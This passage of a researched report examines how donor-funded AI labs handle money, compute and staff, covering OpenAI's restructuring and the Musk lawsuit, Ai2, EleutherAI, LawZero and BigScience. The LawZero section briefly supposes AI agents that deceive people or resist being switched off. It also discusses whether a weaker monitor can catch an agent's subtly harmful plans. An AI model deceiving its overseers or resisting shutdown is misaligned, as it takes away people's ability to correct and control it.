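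The lawyers overstated the cost of developing GPT-3, which they put in the billions of dollars. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates put the final training run at about $5 million at 2020 prices. Even with failed experiments and salaries, OpenAI could hardly have spent billions by then, because it had not raised that much. The lawyers' argument is much stronger for later models. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which is most of what the donors gave in four years.

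A more basic objection is that OpenAI's case assumes it had to build the most capable models itself. OpenAI called this necessary in its Charter, but it also said there that helping others to build general AI would fulfil the mission. A charity with $34 million a year could have studied safety or tested other labs' models. OpenAI would answer that companies can ignore such a charity but not the maker of ChatGPT. It has a point, but this argument about influence would justify almost any structure that raised enough money.

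OpenAI also needed to attract researchers who could get shares elsewhere. Its lawyers argued that giving them a stake in the company served the mission. The lawyers were replying to petitioners who thought these stakes had given the staff a financial interest in maximising profit. Both can be true, since a researcher attracted by a stake also loses money if the charity holds the company back.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

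By 2024 the capped-profit structure was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could turn their investments into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A 2025 round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, could shrink by half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

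In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but would no longer be in charge.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October in response to news reports of the plan. California was investigating by January 2025, and Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, put a "Proceed with Caution" notice on OpenAI's page. In February Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI dismissed the bid as an attempt to disrupt its fundraising. That may well have been the motive, but the bid also put a public price on assets that OpenAI hoped to value in private.

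On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to stop the plan. They argued that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets and that the change would leave every important decision to a corporate board with no duty to the public. They said the assets should go to charities fully independent of OpenAI. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became companies. Two weeks later former OpenAI employees also asked the attorneys general to block the plan. Some of them had told the court in Musk's case that nonprofit control had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent".

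OpenAI gave up the plan on 5 May, so the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. In their letter ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers called it a misconception that OpenAI was proposing to remove the nonprofit's control. OpenAI was no longer proposing this, but it had been when the petitioners wrote. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

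The petitioners did not get the independent charities they wanted. But two state officials got OpenAI to keep its charity in control after the company had publicly decided to end that control, even though investors were pressing hard for the change. This reversal is good evidence that charity law can restrain an AI lab when it tries to change its structure.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

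Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation does, but the Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or most of its business, or let other shareholders vote on directors. The Foundation can therefore stay in control even if new share issues reduce its stake from 26% to 5%.

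On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Delaware law, which ordinarily requires a PBC's directors to balance the two. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to publish the Charter as the principles it follows in pursuing its mission, and to report publicly on its progress at least once a year.

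Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. During that time the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so one who objected would have to persuade the board or go to court within about three weeks.

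The two boards also overlap. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. The rest can serve on both, so they can appoint themselves to the company's board and then supervise their own decisions. OpenAI's remedy is annual training on the duties of each role.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit's largest loss was the cap on investors' returns. Investors in the new company hold ordinary shares with no upper limit on returns, and the nonprofit no longer receives what is left after investors reach their maximum. Neither attorney general's document mentions the cap or puts a value on the nonprofit's claim to that remainder. However, Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal, and California agreed not to object, on the basis that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

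Whether it was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Call the total that investors and staff could receive under their caps C, and the total value that the company eventually pays out V. Under the old rules the nonprofit received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Now it receives 0.26 × V. OpenAI never published C. If it was $500 billion, the results are:

| Total value paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
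|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off under the new deal if OpenAI becomes a large but fairly normal company, and it gets money much sooner. It is far worse off if OpenAI makes the kind of fortune the founders designed the cap for. These sums leave out the nonprofit's own capped stake, which improves the old deal somewhat, and the new shares that will dilute the 26%. But OpenAI has promised the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would give back part of the upside but not most of it.

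The nonprofit also lost its say over when Microsoft's rights end. A panel of independent experts must now confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has built general AI, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirms the claim. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion at the time of the deal, roughly ten times what it had invested.

### The mission in the tax filings

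OpenAI rewrote its mission while its structure changed. US charities have to describe their mission on their tax return every year, and in 2016 OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good, while staying "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

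Willison's comparison of the filings shows how OpenAI's stated aim changed. In 2018 OpenAI removed the sentence about sharing openly. In 2021 its aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to describe AI that "safely benefits humanity". The phrase about financial return stayed in through 2023, although in 2019 OpenAI had taken on investors who expected a return.

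OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states the mission in a single sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Altman signed the return in November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring.

The loss of the phrase about financial return is more telling than the loss of "safely", because a nonprofit whose wealth consists of shares in one company can't honestly call itself unconstrained by financial return. OpenAI did not invent the new sentence for the restructuring, since it is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter. "Safely" also remains further down the same form, where OpenAI describes its work as building AI "that safely benefits humanity". The attorneys general rely on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation rather than on the tax return, and Delaware's officials describe that mission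 as including the safe development and distribution of general AI.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had broken it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business, and that they had enriched themselves in the process. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion to a charitable trust rather than to him. California's attorney general refused in April 2025 to let him sue on the state's behalf, so he had to rely on his position as a donor.

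OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come without conditions, and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Goldman (2026) reported on 18 May in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

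The main claim had a three-year time limit, so Musk could not base it on anything he should have known about before 2021. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment in 2019. A donor who suspects that a charity is drifting from its purpose therefore has to sue early, while the change still looks modest. The verdict does not show whether OpenAI broke a promise.

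Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because when someone should have known something is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The jury was only advisory, which is unusual and may give Musk's lawyers some help. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor saying that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would then review the trial judge's decision alone. If Musk won the appeal, he would most likely get another hearing on the trust question, not the $150 billion.

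### A very rich charity

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee and $14.7 million in assets, according to its tax return. It received $4,433 in donations that year and gave away $7.6 million. These accounts barely reflected its control of a company that investors valued at $157 billion.

A year later the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a *New York Times* report on its new tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). On 31 December 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in company shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. That year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it owned at year's end.

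That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was. It had owned the shares for only two months, and shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell than listed ones. The Foundation counts as a public charity, so it is exempt from the US law that requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. For the Foundation, 5% would be more than $8 billion.

The Foundation has since increased its giving. An advisory panel that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had urged OpenAI to put much more money into its nonprofit (Fortune, 2026). In March the Foundation said it aimed to spend $1 billion in 2026, partly on disease research and partly on protecting society from AI risks such as biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants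 over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

Other nonprofits worry more about who is in charge than about the size of the grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports doubts about the Foundation's independence from the company and its accountability to anyone else. Nearly all its wealth depends on the price of OpenAI's shares, so if its board stopped an important product for safety reasons, it would also cut the money available for curing diseases. The nonprofit also had a financial interest in the company's success under the cap, but it was much more distant.

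### Listing on the stock market

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman ruled out 2026 a few weeks later. He thought it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

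Altman also defended what he called OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure". He said the company had put up with it for so long because it had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. Two years earlier, OpenAI had proposed giving up the part of the structure that best protects such decisions. There were also financial reasons to wait, since markets were volatile and shares in Musk's SpaceX had fallen quickly after a strong start that summer.

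A stock market listing would leave the Class N shares in place, so the Foundation would still choose the directors. But shareholders could sue the directors much more easily. To sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, they would need to hold $2 million worth of shares, down from 2% of the company, which was worth $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. If the suit concerned a delayed product, the directors could answer that they may consider only the mission on safety matters, so a court might first have to decide whether the delay was a safety matter or a business one.

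## What happened to donor-funded labs that stayed nonprofit?

OpenAI's founders decided that donors could never pay for general AI, so they brought in investors. Ai2 and EleutherAI faced the same rising costs but stayed charities. Although they had no shareholders to satisfy, they still had to get money, compute and skilled staff from people and companies with their own plans.

Organisation theorists call the resulting pressure resource dependence. An organisation tends to accommodate whoever supplies the resources it cannot do without. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), arguing that a supplier gains influence when the organisation badly needs the resource, few others can supply it, and the supplier is free to decide who gets it. The supplier doesn't have to make threats or give orders. If a lab's researchers know that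 their only large funder likes climate projects, they will propose climate projects, and after a few years the lab may be mostly a climate institute.

In AI, the pressure comes from three groups. Funders can attach conditions to their money or stop giving it. Chip makers and cloud companies can decide which projects get compute. Researchers can move to an employer that offers more funding and compute, along with higher pay. The nondistribution constraint keeps funders from taking a lab's surplus, but it doesn't prevent any of this.

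Companies also depend on their suppliers, as OpenAI did on Microsoft. But a company with a demanding investor can sell shares to another investor, while a charity has no shares to sell and has to find another donor.

### From a yearly budget to proposals

The Chronicle of Philanthropy says that Paul Allen "endowed" Ai2 with $125 million. An endowment is usually a fund that an institution owns and invests, spending only the returns. At a typical 5% a year, $125 million would yield about $6 million, or roughly $31,000 for each of Ai2's 200 or so employees, which would not cover their salaries, let alone their computers.

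Ai2 therefore relied on new money from Allen's company, Vulcan, and later from his estate. By 2023 it was looking for other funders and earning more from its startup incubator, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Apple had bought one earlier spin-off, Xnor.ai, in 2020 for an estimated $200 million.

Ai2's main supporter today is the Fund for Science and Technology. Allen left instructions for setting up this foundation, which has $3.1 billion and had its public launch in August 2025. In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the fund would no longer finance Ai2's overall annual budget and would instead give grants for specific proposals. These people expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. The fund replied that Ai2's "work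 and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its wider strategy.

When Ai2 had a yearly budget, its leaders could spend a large part of it on training a language model and answer for the results afterwards. Under the new process, they have to persuade the funder before each project starts. This suits a wildlife tracker or a climate model, which has a clear use and a fairly predictable cost. Funding for a large language model is harder to justify, because companies will probably have released a better one by the time it is ready.

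The fund has a reasonable case, though. If it spent 5% of its assets each year, it would have about $155 million for AI, bioscience and the environment together. Training GPT-4 alone would have used up most of that. Spending all of it on Ai2 could hardly have kept the lab at the frontier, while the same money can support a lot of applied science. The fund also supports a project at the Allen Institute, a separate research institute, to build open AI models and tools for designing biological systems, according to the institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*.

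Ai2 had already begun to choose work that companies were not doing, and the new funding process strengthened that tendency. Ted Schmitt, who runs its conservation projects, told the Chronicle in early 2025 that Ai2 no longer needed to do some things because companies had the money and business models to do them. He saw gaps in policy, ethics, safety and access for poorer countries. Ai2's tools by then included Skylight, which detects illegal fishing, and EarthRanger, which tracks wildlife.

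### Chips from Nvidia, a grant from Google

Ai2's largest source of compute is a five-year, $152 million programme to build open AI models for science. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is contributing $77 million, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, is providing the rest. The total averages about $30 million a year, slightly less than OpenAI's donors gave it each year in the late 2010s, when training a leading model was far cheaper.

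The programme's first cluster of Nvidia chips came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that such a cluster is worth more to science than its size suggests, because Ai2 publishes its experiments as well as the finished model. It estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of the effort of training a model in some cases. If a lab spent 82 of 100 chip-hours on experiments and published everything, a second lab that could skip half of that work would save 41 chip-hours, which it could not do if a closed company had kept the same experiments private.

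The argument is sound, but the saving goes to other labs, including commercial ones, and doesn't help Ai2 catch up. Ai2 still has to ration its own chips. In October 2026 it described a new scheduler that gives research teams time budgets and a fair share of the cluster (Ai2, *Latest research*).

Ai2's openness also suits Nvidia better than it would suit a rival model-maker, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and gains when more people train and run models, whoever made them. The programme's scientific purpose has some effect on the work on Olmo, Ai2's family of fully open language models. Olmo remains general-purpose, but its researchers now consult scientists about what the next models should do for them.

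In November 2026, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*. Ai2 will use the money to turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. It plans to add the ocean, make the model more reliable in a warmer world and release the training code. Ai2 says Google Research is providing technical support.

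Google is supplying money, compute and expertise, and Ai2 is starting from Google's own model. The result should be useful to the public, and it won't compete with anything important that Google sells. A single grant of this size, less than a twentieth of the NSF and Nvidia programme, is unlikely to change Ai2's direction. A dozen such grants might, because companies have little reason to fund a charity to build rivals to their main products. Ai2 wants more partners. Its job advert for a *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* describes a "reinvigorated partnerships function" at an institute that "runs lean".

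### The Olmo team goes to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Asked why Farhadi couldn't do this at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep pace with those companies was the best use of philanthropic money.

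Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and the research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo, Ai2's best-known product. By May at least ten people had gone from Ai2 to Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team, GeekWire reported. An Ai2 spokesperson called this "a small number of departures". They were about 5% of the staff, but they included many of the people who knew how to build Olmo.

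They joined a team that Microsoft had set up in November 2025 to build what its head, Mustafa Suleyman, calls "humanist superintelligence". The launch followed Microsoft's renegotiated deal with OpenAI (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Microsoft, too, was trying to escape a dependence, in its case on OpenAI's models. It could hire researchers and buy chips to do so, and some of those researchers came from a charity that could not match its resources.

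GeekWire's sources thought the change in Ai2's funding helped to explain why people who built models left. The timing fits, since Hilf said that he and Farhadi had discussed the transition for about six months, so their talks began around September 2025, a month after the fund's launch. But Hilf also said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so the researchers were not leaving because the money had run out. They may have been thinking about funding after 2026, or they may have wanted more compute than any charity could offer.

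Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training (the stage that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant), left in June. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he wrote that changes were clearly coming once Ai2 had released Olmo 3, and that he never managed to start another big post-training project. He was proud of Olmo's influence but described the models as "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size. He had nearly joined a company himself and did not blame colleagues who did. He faulted the system for giving scientists too little support for work in the public interest.

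Lambert's account is especially useful because he had little reason to exaggerate. He praised Ai2 warmly and thought it still had plenty of resources for good research. He also stayed in the nonprofit world and now runs Trillium Labs, which Interconnects describes as a nonprofit working on the open science of frontier AI. Lambert (2026) returned to the problem of compute in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warning that the most advanced post-training was rapidly becoming too expensive for outsiders, as pretraining had by 2023. He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of funding and commitment.

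The three channels reinforce one another. A lab that can't promise another large training run will find it harder to keep the people who want to work on one. Once they leave, funders have less reason to believe the lab could carry one out.

### What Ai2 does now

Ai2 still trains language models from scratch, but the new ones are small. Its last flagship family was Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025 and updated a month later. The largest version had 32 billion parameters, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* presented it as a way to lead open-source AI. Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters, in March 2026.

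On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest took about a week to train on 128 chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 5.27 trillion tokens needs

6 × 2.7 × 10⁹ × 5.27 × 10¹² ≈ 8.5 × 10²² operations,

a little over a quarter of what GPT-3 took in 2020. At $5 per chip-hour, that final run would cost just over $100,000.

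Ai2 made these models small because researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. It trained all five sizes with the same recipe and published 1,707 snapshots taken during training. Researchers can use these to find out when a model learned to do arithmetic, for example, or take an early snapshot and train it differently. The largest model scores about as well as a slightly bigger one trained on more than twice as much text. This is valuable science, but it doesn't put Ai2 among the labs that might build general AI.

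Ai2 is still pursuing larger models. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead its research and said in May that the plans included "scaled pretraining", which means training bigger models on more data. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software that can handle models in the trillion-parameter range and that Ai2 is using for the next generation of Olmo. Ai2 would still have to pay for a training run of that size, and it had released no large successor to Olmo 3 by the end of November.

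Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive in March, as he had when the first chief executive left in 2022. The board began looking for someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, a combination Hilf admitted was rare. *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, an undated AI Engineer profile that cites figures from August 2026, still describes Clark as the interim head.

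Ai2 presents all this as continuity. Clark said in May that Paul Allen had created the institute to take a longer view and to work in the open. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argued that trust in AI depends on independent researchers being able to examine the evidence, and that smaller institutions need a way to build advanced systems of their own. "We're not here to make profits," it added. Ai2 has kept its openness and its charitable status. But of the ten monthly headlines from February to November 2026 in its *Newsletter archive*, only March's announced a new general-purpose language model that Ai2 had trained from scratch. Most of the others were about robots, climate, health and software agents.

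### EleutherAI turns down $100 million

EleutherAI began with no budget. Its volunteers could write the code for an open GPT-3 in their spare time but could not afford the chips to train it. Google let them use its own AI chips free of charge through a programme for researchers, and they trained their first models on these, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the compute for their next model, GPT-NeoX-20B. When EleutherAI released it in February 2022, it was among the largest language models anyone could download, but it had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

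Donated compute made EleutherAI's models possible but also limited their size. A cloud company may be glad to lend spare chips to a popular open project, since this advertises its service. It will be less willing to lend thousands of chips for months when paying customers are waiting. Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided compute for EleutherAI's Pythia models in 2023 and was in serious financial trouble a year later.

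By early 2025 EleutherAI had an annual budget of under $3 million, the Chronicle reported. Its backers were two foundations, Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, and two AI companies, Stability AI and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, said she turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times the annual budget, if EleutherAI gave up its 501(c)(3) nonprofit status.

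EleutherAI stayed a charity, but OpenAI's change of form still hurt it, according to Biderman, who is the only source for this account. Foundations kept asking Biderman how they could know that EleutherAI would not "pull an OpenAI". A nonprofit lab that turns down investors can therefore still lose donors who expect it to accept investors later.

It also lost staff. Biderman said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired people away for three or four times their pay. A volunteer group can replace some of them because newcomers can join easily, and hundreds of volunteers still contributed in 2025. But people who come and go can run many small projects much more easily than they can train a large model.

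EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open models because, Biderman explained, others were doing this with far bigger budgets. DeepSeek, a Chinese company then famous for its low costs, said its model cost about $6 million to train, twice EleutherAI's total spending in a year. EleutherAI now studies how models reach their decisions, maintains training datasets and software that other researchers use, and advises on policy.

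This was partly a sign of success, since by 2023 companies such as Meta had started to release models that researchers could examine. But those companies rarely released the training data or the snapshots saved during training, so EleutherAI provided both with Pythia, a family of models in several sizes, all trained in the same way. Ai2 copied the idea for its small models of November 2026 and called Pythia one of the most widely used families of its kind. Both charities, which had once built open rivals to commercial language models, were now building small models for scientists to study.

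### Conjecture

EleutherAI co-founders Connor Leahy and Sid Black started a for-profit company, Conjecture, in London in 2022 with Gabriel Alfour. They wanted to work out how to keep advanced AI under human control, and hoped to earn money from products later. Early investors included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

Conjecture was also far more secretive than EleutherAI. Its policy was to keep research private unless someone made the case for sharing it, because work on how AI systems function might also help others build more powerful ones. Leahy became one of the most outspoken critics of the race to build general AI. People from one of the field's most open nonprofits had set up a company and published less, and they gave safety as the reason. They worried more about the danger than about the profit motive, and they thought investors could fund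 safety research faster than donors would. Conjecture therefore depended on investors, who would eventually expect a return, instead of on donors.

### LawZero declines to race

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It received $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Press reports at the time gave a figure of about US$30 million, so the figure from Be Giant, a Canadian site, is probably in Canadian dollars. The donors included Open Philanthropy, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, which former Google head Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy.

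OpenAI and most other AI companies are developing agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio worries that a very capable agent might deceive people or resist being switched off to reach its goal. LawZero is instead working on what he calls a Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, given the evidence. It could also be used as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if this probability was above a set limit.

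A lab with this aim doesn't have to be first, but LawZero may need models nearly as capable as the ones it checks, because a guardrail is of little use if the agent can plan harm too subtle for it to recognise. But spotting a bad plan is often easier than devising one, so a smaller model may be enough to monitor a larger one. Researchers don't yet know how far this holds for very capable systems. LawZero's success also depends on the racing companies adopting its guardrail, either by choice or because governments require it.

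Someone could misuse even a pure predictor by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out each answer, which would turn it into an agent. LawZero may therefore have a safety reason not to publish its strongest models.

Public money now matters more to LawZero than philanthropy. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The full amount would be more than seven times what its first donors gave. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership for "sovereign compute" in Canada, meaning computing capacity under national control. LawZero's system was still under development in November 2026.

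Having two government funders should make LawZero less dependent on either, and neither can profit from it as a shareholder would. But governments are interested in sovereign computing partly to avoid relying on American companies. If they come to see LawZero as a national alternative to those companies, they may press it to deliver quickly, much as fear of Japan drove MCC's members in the 1980s.

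### Four different outcomes

Donor-funded labs have ended up in four different situations, and charity law gives officials a say in only one of them.

| Outcome | What changes | Example | Do officials have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Investors gain rights to profits, and perhaps control | OpenAI | Yes, attorneys general can review it |
| Loss of staff | The charity keeps its assets, but its expertise moves to a company | Ai2 in 2026 | No, employees are free to leave |
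| Narrower scope | The lab stays a charity and stops trying to match the largest models | EleutherAI; increasingly Ai2 | Hardly ever, if the new work fits the mission |
| Refusal to compete | The lab decides for safety reasons not to build what its rivals are building | LawZero; MIRI after its change of mind | No |

OpenAI had to negotiate with two states for about a year before it could restructure, but Microsoft needed no permission to hire the core of Ai2's Olmo team. It also did not have to compensate the charity for the years spent developing their skills. The public kept access to the models, data and code that Ai2 had already published, which a closed lab would not have released.

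From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a charity isn't building the most powerful models because it lacks the money or because it doesn't want to compete. A large enough gift might bring Ai2 back to large-scale training, which its staff still hope to do. LawZero received a large commitment and is spending it on a different kind of system. EleutherAI is harder to classify because the $100 million it refused came with a condition, and nobody is known to have offered it that much as a gift.

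## Have publicly funded consortia stayed more independent?

Computing power was the hardest resource for Ai2 and EleutherAI to get, and some governments already own it. A supercomputer that a state bought for physicists and climate scientists can also train language models, and a research consortium can apply for time on it. The state has no rival product to protect and doesn't expect a financial return. But a consortium also needs engineers, software and users, and it has usually had to get those from companies.

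### From application to finished model

A consortium normally starts by asking a public agency for a fixed number of chip-hours over a set period. In France the agency is GENCI, which allocates time on the national supercomputers. In the European Union, researchers and companies can also apply to EuroHPC, a joint body that runs shared machines for the EU and its member states. EuroHPC takes applications through regular calls, and its AI hubs have several modes of access, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*.

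A consortium's members split into groups that choose the data, design the model, write the training software and plan the tests. A small team has to carry out the training run, because someone must be able to fix a crash in the middle of the night without waiting for a committee. Each partner usually owns what its staff produce, but this matters less under an open licence because everyone may use the result.

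When a consortium's grant ends, the computer it used goes to the next applicant. The model's weights stay online, but nobody has a budget to improve them. To build another model, the consortium has to apply again, and its members go back to their ordinary jobs in the meantime. A company can pay for its next model with revenue from sales or money from investors.

### BigScience

BigScience, the best-known of these projects, began with a company, Hugging Face. In early 2021 Thomas Wolf, one of its co-founders, discussed an open rival to GPT-3 with the people who ran Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. They modelled the project partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ran it as a year-long research workshop from May 2021. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people from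 66 countries and 250 organisations took part. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it had no board, bank account or employees.

GENCI granted the computer time, and a centre of the national research organisation CNRS ran the machine, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model. The grant was worth about €3 million. Training used 384 Nvidia chips for nearly four months, from March to July 2022, for a total of about 1.08 million chip-hours.

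Working groups made most decisions. *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the project, describes separate groups for questions such as model architecture and training engineering. Participants also had a real say over the data. The organisers began with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, and any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select the sources. BLOOM covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, several of which a company would have had little commercial reason to include.

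Hugging Face did much of the work that volunteers could not, assigning more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training and paying for the infrastructure that Jean Zay did not provide. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia helped with the training software, which their companies had developed. Google supplied the chips for the main experiments on BLOOM's design through the same research programme that had helped EleutherAI. In these experiments, a BigScience task force looked for the best architecture and training objective before the full training run. According to its paper, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), the task force trained and tested all its models on Google's chips, apart from some early trials on Jean Zay.

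None of these companies seems to have diverted the project from its purpose. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models through its website, so a large open model suited it. The participants got the multilingual model they wanted and published it under a licence that banned certain uses. Still, if Hugging Face had withdrawn its engineers in early 2022, BigScience would probably have been unable to train a model of this size, even with access to a supercomputer.

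The single grant also left no room for a second try. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took

6 × 176 × 10⁹ × 366 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

Less than three weeks after the run began, DeepMind published a study showing that most large models were too big for the amount of text they trained on, and suggested about 20 tokens per parameter. On that basis, BigScience would have done better to use the same computer time to train a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. It had collected far less text than that, so it could hardly have switched to such a model partway through. OpenAI and Google had made the same misjudgement with their own models, but they could afford to train new ones.

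Later in 2022, Stanford researchers ranked BLOOM below the original GPT-3, which was then more than two years old. They tested the models mainly in English, which was not BLOOM's main strength. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions but never trained a successor. Mistral, a French AI company, was founded in 2023, and three of the 18 people who wrote the paper on its first model had also worked on BLOOM. France had paid for the computer time on which some of Mistral's early staff learned to train large models, much as Ai2's donors did for people who later joined Microsoft.

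### BigCode and the question of who decides

Hugging Face started a second collaboration, BigCode, in September 2022 with ServiceNow, an American business software company, to build models that write computer code. BigCode copied BigScience's open membership and working groups, but the two companies paid for most of the project, and one employee from each led the steering committee.

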